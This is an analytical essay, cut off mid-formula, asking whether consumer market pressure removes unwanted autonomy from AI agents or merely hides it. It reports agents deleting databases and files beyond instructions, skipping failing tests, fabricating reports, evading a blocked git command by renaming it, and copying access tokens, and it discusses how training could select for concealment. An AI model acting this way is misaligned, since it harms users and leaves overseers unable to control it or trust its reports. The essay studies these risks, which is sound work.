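# Will Consumer Market Pressure Remove Unwanted Autonomy from AI Agents, or Only Its Visible Signs?

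## What hidden hazards and unwanted autonomy are

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as editing files, running code, sending messages and buying things. Agents sometimes do more than the person asked. Some writers expect the market to fix this because customers who lose their files will switch to other products, as they say buyers once did with unsafe cars and aircraft. Others reply that customers can punish only what they notice, so the market may favour agents whose overstepping is hard to see.

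A case from July 2025 shows the difficulty. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software from plain-language instructions. On the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reported, he found that the agent had deleted a live company database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. By his account, relayed by SFist (2025), the agent had also fabricated reports and user data and written that recovery was impossible. After Lemkin complained publicly, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to Fortune (2025), announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better tools for undoing changes, and a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the code. Lemkin remained a customer after what he called "mega improvements".

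If the next version of such an agent runs for six months and nobody complains of a deleted database, the agent may have stopped overriding freezes. It may also still override them where nobody looks, or a backup may restore the data before anyone misses it. The customer sees no problem in any of these cases. Market selection is the process by which sellers keep and copy the products that buyers choose and drop the rest. It can act on the difference between an agent that has stopped overriding freezes and one that hasn't only if buyers can somehow detect it.

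### Delegated and unwanted autonomy

Definitions of an agent vary. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, counts a system as an agent if it takes in information from its surroundings, reasons over it with some autonomy, and acts toward goals set by a user. The study measures autonomy by how much the system does between one moment of human involvement and the next. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so the same model may have more autonomy in one product than in another.

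Delegated autonomy is the freedom to act that a user deliberately gives an agent. Any request delegates some of it. Users who type "fix this bug" don't list the steps, and Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that such an instruction gives the agent considerable discretion. Unwanted autonomy is action by an agent beyond what its user or owner authorised.

Some cases of unwanted autonomy arise in everyday tasks. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he came back from lunch to find his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes gone. He recovered them only because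 Dropbox keeps its own copies of old versions. Cheating on a task is also unwanted autonomy. Mittal and colleagues studied Reddit users, including a programmer who had asked an agent to make some failing tests pass. The agent marked the tests to be skipped.

Wang and colleagues call an overstep of this kind a "boundary violation" and found one in 261 of their 695 incidents. Public incident records cover only what reached the press, however, so they can't be used to measure how often agents overstep in daily use. Another term is "overeagerness," which Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use only when an agent goes too far while still pursuing the user's goal. They distinguish this from sabotage, where the agent works toward some other goal.

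Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, turn the idea into a formula. Let *A* be the set of actions that a request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action *op* is overeager if

*op* ∉ *A*, and (*op* changes the state of the machine, or *op* reads from a sensitive place listed in advance).

The difficulty is with the word "implicitly". In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, a user casually asks for a folder of five files to be tidied: two pieces of junk, two project files, and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when given a terse version of the request. Qu and colleagues then ran pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user permitted. Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time without that statement and never with it. Ordinary users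 seldom write such a statement, so a test that includes one will pass agents that overstep in everyday use.

In one borderline case, a developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. But the test folder contained 614 Windows links to the live files, and the agent followed them during its clean-up, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The developer's account is the only one, and the original post is gone. If the account is right, the agent seems to have misread the file system rather than misjudged its permissions, and Qu and colleagues treat failures of capability as a separate problem. The definition used here depends on the action and not its cause, so the deletion counts, although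 a fix would have to address the cause.

The other case is overreach that the user approves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the request. In the group that wrote its own standing rules, 148 of these oversteps went through, 133 of them after the participant approved the action in a prompt. Clicking "allow" authorises the action, at least formally, so a seller can convert some unwanted autonomy into delegated autonomy by adding a dialog box, without changing how the agent behaves.

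### What a buyer can judge, and when

A hidden hazard is a danger in a product that the buyer cannot detect by inspecting the product or using it normally. Economists classify goods by whether and when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them.

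Repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples of credence goods. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones could have lasted much longer. A patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels no different from one who has lost a diseased one. A bad result does not prove bad work either, since a tooth can start to ache even though the dentist missed nothing.

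| | Car | Medicine | Program | Agent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (before purchase) | Number of seats | Tablet or syrup | Price, supported devices | Which accounts it requests access to |
| Experience (in use) | Noise on the motorway | Whether a painkiller stops a headache | Frequent crashes | Buying eggs unasked |
| Credence (perhaps never) | Whether the brake shoes needed changing | A small added risk of heart disease | Quiet copying of personal data | Getting round a security control while finishing the job |

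The labels apply to individual features, since one car has features in all three rows. They also depend on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor, or a member of a doctor's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. Similarly, one participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues compares the files line by line before and after every job, so a silent edit is an experience good for this person. Baude noticed that a syllabus was missing, but he might not have noticed a missing paragraph until the lecture.

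Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of agent failure for how serious they were and how easy to notice. Failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Several forms of unwanted autonomy were rated both serious and hard to notice: bypassing security controls, taking consequential steps without asking, and giving sub-agents too much power. These ratings are impressions from 14 to 17 people per failure, and people who had never encountered a failure tended to rate it as both more serious and harder to notice than people who had. Only 5 of 17 raters said that an agent had ever bypassed a security control on them, but that count leaves out anyone who didn't notice it happening.

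Sellers often see more of what an agent does than its users do. Lim and Neo describe how Anthropic and OpenAI found oversteps by monitoring their own internal traffic, which outsiders cannot inspect. In one case, a safeguard blocked a programming tool called git, and Claude Mythos 5 got around it by giving the tool another name. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had asked it only to keep the job running. A user who checked only whether the job was running would have seen nothing wrong.

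Some hazards are hidden from the seller as well as the buyer. Unlike the dishonest mechanic, who knows that the old brake shoes were fine, the maker of an agent may not know what the agent will do. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, liken training agents to writing an incomplete contract because the designer cannot write down every case, and so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

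In economic models, competition keeps sellers of credence goods honest only under some assumptions. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, it does so if customers are alike, splitting the diagnosis from the repair would be wasteful, and either the customer can verify what the seller did or the law makes the seller liable for inadequate treatment. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model customers who lack the expertise to assess the service before or after buying it, and find no equilibrium without fraud.

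Even with experience, people can be slow to learn how far to rely on AI systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which participants could hand decisions to AI systems of uneven quality. Without any information on quality, participants used the systems too little when bad ones were rare and too much when bad ones were common, and they improved only slightly over the rounds. Quality in this market meant accuracy, which is much easier to judge than obedience.

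### The channels of market pressure

Buyers can put direct pressure on a seller in two ways, by switching to another seller or by complaining, and they often do one without the other. Lemkin complained publicly online but kept his subscription. Customers of the coding tool Cursor did both after its support agent, signing as "Sam", told them that a login fault resulted from a one-device policy that did not exist. Wang and colleagues record public complaints and reports of cancelled subscriptions.

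To complain about a product, customers must also trace the harm to it. This is called attribution, and customers do not always attribute harm to the seller. After the 48,000-file deletion, developers on Reddit blamed the victim for not keeping remote backups, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

Owners, journalists and consumer groups can demand a recall, in which the seller withdraws or repairs products it has already sold. A rough equivalent in software is disabling a feature, as Figma did when one of its design features kept reproducing Apple's weather app. Investors, most of whom need not have used the product, push the share price down when they expect lost sales, fines or damages. Lawsuits involve injured people, their lawyers and the courts. Programmers have brought a class action against GitHub, alleging that its Copilot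 assistant reproduces open-source code without crediting it. Lawsuits are only partly a market channel, because private people start them but public rules determine who pays.

When an agency compels a recall, imposes a fine or bans a product, the pressure comes from a regulator, not from buyers' choices. Historical cases often mix the two. A carmaker may recall a model because of an agency's order, falling sales or both, and its share price may drop because investors expect a fine rather than because drivers have lost faith. Safer cars after a recall are therefore weak evidence for the power of buyers until we know whether buyers or an agency forced the recall.

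### What a seller can do about a hazard

A seller under pressure from any of these channels has three options: remove the hazard, hide it, or leave it in place and pay for the damage.

Replit's separation of the two databases removes one route to disaster whatever the agent does, and may well have been the company's best option. But it does not show that the agent now respects a freeze. An agent that ignores a freeze in the development database is still exceeding its authorisation, even though it can do less damage there.

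Concealment here means lowering the chance that anyone detects a hazard without removing it, whether or not anybody intends this. Suppose a developer adjusts an agent until complaints about lost files fall. They could fall because the agent deletes fewer files or because it admits to fewer deletions. In the September case, the developer learned of the loss from the agent itself, which reported that it had broken something. That report was a visible sign, meaning evidence of a hazard that a buyer, tester or monitor can observe. Signs like this are already unreliable. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit posts, about one in ten concerned an agent that reported actions it had never taken.

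Companies can also leave the hazard in place and pay customers for the harm, which is probably a common response. Refunding a $31 grocery order costs less than retraining a model. A company can do this for years if the harms are small and few customers notice them, and it can combine payment with either of the other responses, depending on what each costs.

There are three views in the debate about how sellers respond to market pressure. The first is that buyers notice enough unwanted autonomy, soon enough, for the sellers who remove it to win. The second is that buyers select only against visible signs, so a seller who hides the behaviour does as well as one who removes it. The third is that outside testing and legal liability, not market pressure alone, determine whether sellers remove the behaviour or only its signs.

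## The view that buyers will select for obedient AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI companies is a form of natural selection and will therefore produce selfish machines. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that competition selects among AI systems but deny that it must favour selfish ones. Their argument is the most careful defence of the view that buyers will select for obedient AI, and it starts from the history of dogs.

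### How breeders made dogs obedient

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how many descendants they leave, and descendants resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich agree that products in a market can meet all three. Companies sell different models, customers prefer some to others, and developers build new versions from old ones.

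Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. In the wild nobody does, and animals that grab food and fight off rivals tend to leave more young. Dog breeders, by contrast, have usually killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from mating, and the result is many breeds whose meekness and obedience are "the very opposite of selfishness". Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which kind of animal will result.

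Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems meet that test because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models for space. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought that a disobedient system would be "severely unfit and soon die out".

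This argument can hold even under fierce competition, because the outcome depends on what wins customers, not on how hard companies compete for them. Airlines compete hard, and their passengers want to arrive safely, so airlines publish their safety records, investigate every accident and risk ruin if they let standards slip. Boudry and Friederich give the example of Pan Am. The 1988 bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie, Scotland, revealed serious security failures, and they write that the costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also point out that nuclear energy became one of the safest sources of power per unit generated, although early critics had predicted that competing providers would erode safety standards in the rush to build cheap reactors.

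These examples are weaker evidence about buyers than they seem. Households don't choose the reactor that supplies their electricity, so licensing probably did more for nuclear safety than customers did. Pan Am had been losing money for years before Lockerbie. It stopped flying in December 1991, seven months before a New York jury found that it had committed wilful misconduct over the bombing, so the largest payments to families came too late to cause its collapse. Passengers who avoided Pan Am after the bombing may well have contributed, which would support the first view better than the settlements do, but they were reacting to one of the most visible disasters in aviation history.

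Selfishness also differs from unwanted autonomy. Boudry and Friederich use "selfishness" to mean that an agent values its own survival, and perhaps its own reproduction, regardless of what its designers want. Nothing suggests that the agent that deleted William Baude's lecture notes had any such goal. Market selection could remove selfishness completely and still leave agents that delete the wrong folder. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", because the result depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

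### Opacity, ferality and the exchange of 2026

Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI differs from aircraft and reactors. First, a reactor has a fairly short list of known ways to fail, such as loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed. They answer that a system with many uses will also face many kinds of test, and therefore many pressures toward good behaviour. Second, engineers understand why an aircraft flies but often can't explain what a deep learning system does. Boudry and Friederich again answer with the example of breeders, who had never heard of DNA and could act only on what Darwin called "visible characters", but still produced tame dogs. Breeders also had accidents, such as varieties of potato that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

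Boudry and Friederich's largest caveat is that AI systems could "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. If that happened, humans would no longer control which systems reproduced. They agree with Hendrycks that selection would then favour selfish systems, and they want humans to keep control of copying.

The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels think this danger is closer. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They see some current techniques moving toward the ecosystem scenario, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents, including the code it uses to improve them. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still a breeder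 scenario, because humans chose the coding tests that determine which agents are used to produce new ones.

Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with dogs. They argue that breeders select farm animals for traits such as fur colour and milk, which don't make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could close the cognitive gap that lets humans stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human grandmasters without becoming harder to control. That comparison doesn't help much with agents, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while a coding agent can often act on anything its owner's account can reach.

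Another objection is that the original company isn't the only one doing the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and some of those people want engagement, virality or a way past filters. Boudry accepts this but regards it as breeding by many people, much as thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops. He attributes any resulting harm to human purposes, as when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive. This preserves his claim that the selection isn't blind. But the example is awkward for anyone hoping that customers will get better agents, because smokers chose cigarettes and the market kept and copied what they chose.

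Boudry is optimistic about current AI. He writes that when a model behaves deceptively, its developer retrains it and selects against the behaviour in later releases. He cites the policy writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies toward better alignment, meaning that models behave more as people want them to. Part of the evidence is that models score better on alignment tests.

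Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, question what such tests can establish. They write that evaluation of complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers judge what a system does without knowing what produces it, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is "probably true, and not without risk", and repeats that breeders have always worked this way. If testers can miss rare failures, the success of selection depends on how often a fault shows.

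### Reputation as a stake

Unlike breeders, who can stop a dog from mating, customers have to make good behaviour profitable for the seller. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained how this works in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), and Carl Shapiro developed the idea in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). A seller who charges more than the product costs expects profits from future sales, and loses them if customers discover that they have been getting something worse than they paid for.

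A simple version of the model shows how large the stake has to be. Suppose a company earns a profit margin *m* per customer each year from an agent that stays within its permissions. It could save *g* per customer each year by skipping the work that keeps the agent obedient. If it skips this work, customers find out with probability *q* each year, and then they all leave for good. The interest rate is *r*.

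The honest company's future profits, starting next year, have a present value of

*m*/(1 + *r*) + *m*/(1 + *r*)² + *m*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *m*/*r*.

Cheating for one year gains *g* and puts this sum at risk with probability *q*. Honesty therefore pays when *g* ≤ *q* × *m*/*r*, which rearranges to

*m* ≥ *rg*/*q*.

A company that plans to cheat every year until customers find out faces the same condition. Call the value of this plan *C*. The company earns *m* + *g* this year and, with probability 1 − *q*, gets to carry on next year:

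*C* = (*m* + *g*) + (1 − *q*)*C*/(1 + *r*), so *C* = (*m* + *g*)(1 + *r*)/(*r* + *q*).

Honesty, counting this year's profit too, is worth *m*(1 + *r*)/*r*. That is at least as much as *C* exactly when *m* ≥ *rg*/*q*.

With an interest rate of 10% and a saving of $20, the required margin rises steeply as the fault gets harder to notice:

| Chance of detection per year (*q*) | Average wait until detection | Margin needed for honesty to pay |
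|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | $2 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | $4 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | $20 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | $40 |

For a hypothetical company with a margin of $10, honest business is worth $110 per customer. If customers always notice cheating within the year, cheating is worth only $30 per customer, and no sensible company would try it. If they have a 5% chance of noticing, cheating is worth $220.

Klein and Leffler argue that rivals can't compete the margin away by charging less, because informed buyers distrust a price too low to make honesty worthwhile. Sellers compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if the brand fails, such as advertising. In Shapiro's version, a new seller first accepts a loss to build a reputation, and the later premium is the return on that investment.

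Real customers are more forgiving than the ones in the model. Jason Lemkin, for example, kept his Replit subscription after the agent deleted his database. If only half the customers leave on discovering a fault, the required margin doubles. A start-up that may run out of money within a year also cares less about later profits, so it behaves as if *r* were much higher. And a company can gain *g* without deliberately cheating, because it saves money by not finding out whether its agent oversteps.

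For agents, the model supports the first view when oversteps are easy to notice. A customer who receives a dozen eggs he never ordered will notice, so *q* is close to 1 and even a thin margin is enough. An agent that quietly bypasses a security control while finishing the job is closer to the case in the bottom row of the table.

### The record of the self-driving companies

Reputation ought to work well for cars, because crashes are hard to miss. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find that market success among self-driving car companies "has been strongly correlated with safety". They have little faith in unregulated markets, though. Competition drove down safety in American meatpacking, mining and steamboat travel, they write, because customers could not easily judge it and companies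 could push the costs of accidents onto others.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reportedly has a strong safety culture, expanded cautiously and leads on safety outcomes. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had worse safety outcomes. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla has also been aggressive, and critics have often accused it of using customers as beta testers. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Uber had sold its unit, Cruise was about to close, and Tesla faced lawsuits and investigations. They think differences in safety helped cause these outcomes.

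Tesla has not followed the pattern so far. It started selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. That August, a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which its Autopilot was on. The verdict hurt Tesla, but it came from a court and did not drive the company out of the market. Without Tesla, the correlation rests on three companies. Success could also correlate with safety even if riders never thought about it, because Waymo had Alphabet's money and good engineers make a car both safer and more pleasant to ride in.

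By November 2026 Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, and the pressure on it came from regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was its second freeway halt in California that year. Later that month Waymo filed two software recalls (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

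Meanwhile, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, had begun to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. Waymo cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing, and Waymo told the agency it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after that date. The agency has not yet decided whether the fix was inadequate, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

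This evidence shows how little riders contribute to some kinds of safety. Children crossing in front of a school bus and workers repairing a freeway are not Waymo's customers, and a rider whose car passes the bus gets home slightly sooner. The first federal investigation followed a video from Atlanta. None of this proves that Waymo is less safe than human drivers, or that Narayanan and Kapoor ranked the companies wrongly.

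### Who punished Cruise and Boeing

The fall of Cruise shows even more clearly who did the selecting. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown its officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, but had not told the officials about the dragging.

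The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then halted driverless rides in its other cities, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. By then Cruise had admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and had agreed to a $500,000 fine. Riders had little chance to abandon Cruise because the regulator acted first. Narayanan and Kapoor write that losing its licence was "a big part of the reason" Cruise fell behind Waymo, which is hard to reconcile with their description of regulation's role as "small but helpful".

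The Boeing 737 MAX is a counterexample from aviation. Boeing gave the plane a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and left it out of their manuals. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. The airlines that bought the plane employed engineers and professional pilots and were far more expert than the typical buyer of an AI agent, but they didn't know about MCAS before the first crash. They had liked the plane partly because Boeing promised that pilots would need little retraining, which gave Boeing a commercial reason to play down anything new.

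Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019. That June, while the planes were still grounded, the parent company of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Airlines canceled hundreds of orders in 2020, but the pandemic had reduced demand for flights by then, so we can't attribute all the cancellations to safety concerns. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about MCAS.

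Defenders of the first view can reply to both cases that buyers are only one source of selection. Boudry and Friederich list "consumer preferences for safety, stringent regulation and safety standards, and liability laws" as pressures. On this account, an official who suspends a permit is selecting AI systems just as much as a customer who cancels a subscription. The reputation model can include both liability, which adds to what a seller loses on discovery, and inspection, which raises *q*, the chance of detection. If inspectors raise *q* from 5% to 50%, the margin needed in the example falls from $40 to $4.

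I would not call this a dodge if the opponent is Hendrycks.

To answer him, Boudry and Friederich need to show only that people do the selecting, no matter which people. Their reply gives less support to the view that consumers will fix AI agents unaided. If the selectors include regulators and courts, the argument supports expecting obedient agents only where those institutions can find the fault. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that transport has had over a century to develop its safety standards.

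### Whether an agent must be selfish to hide its behaviour

One objection is that an intelligent agent might work out what its breeders are selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would do so only if it already cared about surviving the selection. The objection may therefore be circular, since it seems to assume the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that a truly Darwinian process would take many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, and that designers would have to miss the change or fail to stop it at every stage. They know of no compelling reason to expect designers to fail this way.

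Boudry has since developed the point with an example from biology. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings understands nothing about deception, but the genes for the markings spread when the deception works. He argues that a deployed language model is different, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. *Instrumental succession* argues similarly that the classic arguments for self-preserving AI presuppose some self-interest, and that reported cases of scheming look more like imitation of the human behaviour in training data.

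This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a machine that plots to survive, but it doesn't work for an agent that merely learns to avoid penalties. Suppose a developer trains an agent by trial and error, and a checking program penalises it whenever the number of files in a folder falls. In some runs the agent leaves the files alone, and in others it deletes one and is penalised. In a few it erases a file's contents but keeps the empty file, which brings no penalty. Training makes deletion rarer but doesn't discourage either of the other behaviours. The agent may end up leaving files alone or erasing their contents, and it could learn to do either without wanting anything.

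Customers can have the same effect without any training. Imagine 100 competing agents, of which 60 stay within their permissions, 30 overstep and report it, and 10 overstep without reporting it. Customers drop the 30 they can identify. They are better off, because the share of agents that overstep has fallen from 40% to about 14%. But none of the remaining agents that overstep report it, although none of them planned this outcome.

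Boudry's moth example actually supports this conclusion, since the moth's markings evolved without any intention to deceive. He also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems struggling to survive. Selection of that kind is enough for concealment to develop, because training changes the parameters that lead to penalties and keeps the ones that don't, whether or not the whole system has any interest in the result.

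*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model along these lines. Lineages of AI inherit probabilities of acting as humans want or in a self-directed way, and selection acts on this behaviour even if the AI doesn't reason about its survival. The model's parameters are hard to estimate, so it can't be used to predict how common self-directed behaviour will be, but it shows that selection on AI behaviour doesn't require a selfish agent to begin with. The process would have to go unnoticed for many generations, but this requirement offers little protection, because designers can respond only to oversteps that they or their customers detect, and the oversteps in question go undetected.

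## The view that buyers select only against what they can see

When Boudry and Friederich introduce their comparison between AI companies and breeders, they quote Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." The quotation partly supports their comparison, since breeders could see which dogs bit people. But it also implies that breeders could not have selected against a dog that bit only when there were no witnesses.

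Darwin was contrasting breeders with nature, which "can act on every internal organ". Wolves are more likely to catch a deer with a weak heart, whether or not anyone could have diagnosed it. A farm animal with the same weakness may breed normally if it looks healthy to the farmer. Human selectors can therefore miss hidden traits that nature would act on, which is awkward for Boudry and Friederich, who find it reassuring that people, and not blind nature, select AI systems.

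Darwin also described "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Most customers select agents this way. Someone who cancels a subscription after an agent loses some files wants a better agent for next week's work, and has no reason to investigate faults that never caused trouble.

Selection on a visible trait can still change a hidden one if both have the same cause. Suppose an agent deletes files in front of the user and secretly bypasses security controls, both because its training rewarded it for finishing at any cost. A developer who fixes the cause of the deletions may then fix the other problem too. This is probably the strongest argument that buyers will remove unwanted autonomy. But the link between the two behaviors may weaken if developers train only against what customers complain about.

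### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, whose 2023 argument Boudry and Friederich set out to answer, applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI agents. Agents differ in their goals and in how well they plan. New agents resemble older ones because developers modify earlier versions, reuse training data and imitate successful competitors, and selection does not require exact copies. Some agents spread faster than others because they are cheaper, more accurate or more adaptable.

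Hendrycks then argues that an agent could spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful, since an owner who can't tell the difference will keep either one. He also compares a company that tells its agent never to break the law with one that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so it may behave identically for months, then do better when an illegal shortcut would help and nobody is looking. The same reasoning applies to an agent that respects its permissions only where someone might check.

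Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents they can get because they fear losing to rivals. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he predicts that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

Boudry and Friederich reject one step in this argument. They accept that AI systems will undergo some kind of selection, but object that Hendrycks's prediction of selfish agents relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. They accuse him of switching from a broad meaning of natural selection, which includes breeding, to a narrow one. They agree with a point in his appendix, that the distinction matters little to biological theory, but reply that it is decisive for predicting whether AI will be selfish. Hendrycks's other defence is that competition leaves people with little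 real choice, because market pressure determines the selection when a company picks whichever agent keeps it in business.

This objection weakens Hendrycks's prediction about deception less than his prediction about selfishness, because the prediction about deception doesn't depend on the step his critics reject. Even if a well-meaning person makes every choice, agents that only seem useful will spread along with useful ones if that person can't tell them apart. Hendrycks points out that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm explains that predatory people usually hold back when others would punish them. Volkswagen's diesels similarly ran cleaner during official emissions tests. Power-seeking could spread the same way if extra access helps an agent finish its work and the owner never asks where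 the access came from.

Hendrycks also blames competition for AI companies' move from programs with rules that people could read to deep learning systems that are largely opaque. Deep learning won because it performed better, which suggests that customers will give up the ability to inspect a product in return for performance, although an opaque system is not necessarily disobedient.

### Why better products may not win

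The best-known economic work on hidden quality is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called it probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. The paper's main example is the used car.

Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $20,000, spread evenly, and buyers value every car at half as much again. Every sale would then benefit both sides. But only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $10,000, owners will offer only the cars that they value at less than $10,000. These are worth $5,000 to their owners on average, and so $7,500 to buyers, who refuse to pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At any price *p* up to $20,000, the average car on offer is worth

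1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*

to buyers. This is always less than the price, and a price above $20,000 only makes matters worse, so nobody sells a car.

The market for agents has not collapsed like this, because customers can see most of what they are paying for. Akerlof's result also requires sellers to know more than buyers, and trade resumes in his model when both sides are equally ignorant. Since developers often don't know how their agents will behave, the market for agents may be closer to this case.

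Another of Akerlof's points applies even to ignorant sellers. If buyers judge a product by the average for its kind, a seller who improves it mostly helps competitors. In a market of ten equally large companies selling agents, one might spend $100 per customer to remove a hidden fault. Customers would pay $150 for the improvement if they could tell which agent had it. But they know only that agents have become slightly safer on average, so they would pay $15 more for any of them, and the company would lose $85 per customer on the improvement.

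Akerlof extends the idea to outright cheating. In India, he writes, housewives had to pick through rice from the bazaar to remove stones that sellers had deliberately added, which were the same colour and shape as the grains. Shoppers would have spotted black pebbles at once, so their care gave dishonest sellers a reason to use stones that looked like rice. Akerlof lists guarantees and brand names among the institutions that counteract such problems. But customers have to notice a fault before they can claim on a guarantee or abandon a brand because of it.

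Akerlof's car owners can't change the quality of their cars, but AI companies can decide what to work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study how pay affects such decisions. They give the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could drill the basic skills in the tests.

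A simplified version of their model shows why the opponents could be right. Suppose a developer spends effort *t*₁ on making an agent finish tasks and *t*₂ on keeping it within its permissions. The cost, *C*, depends only on the total effort. Customers reward the two kinds of work at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, so the developer chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

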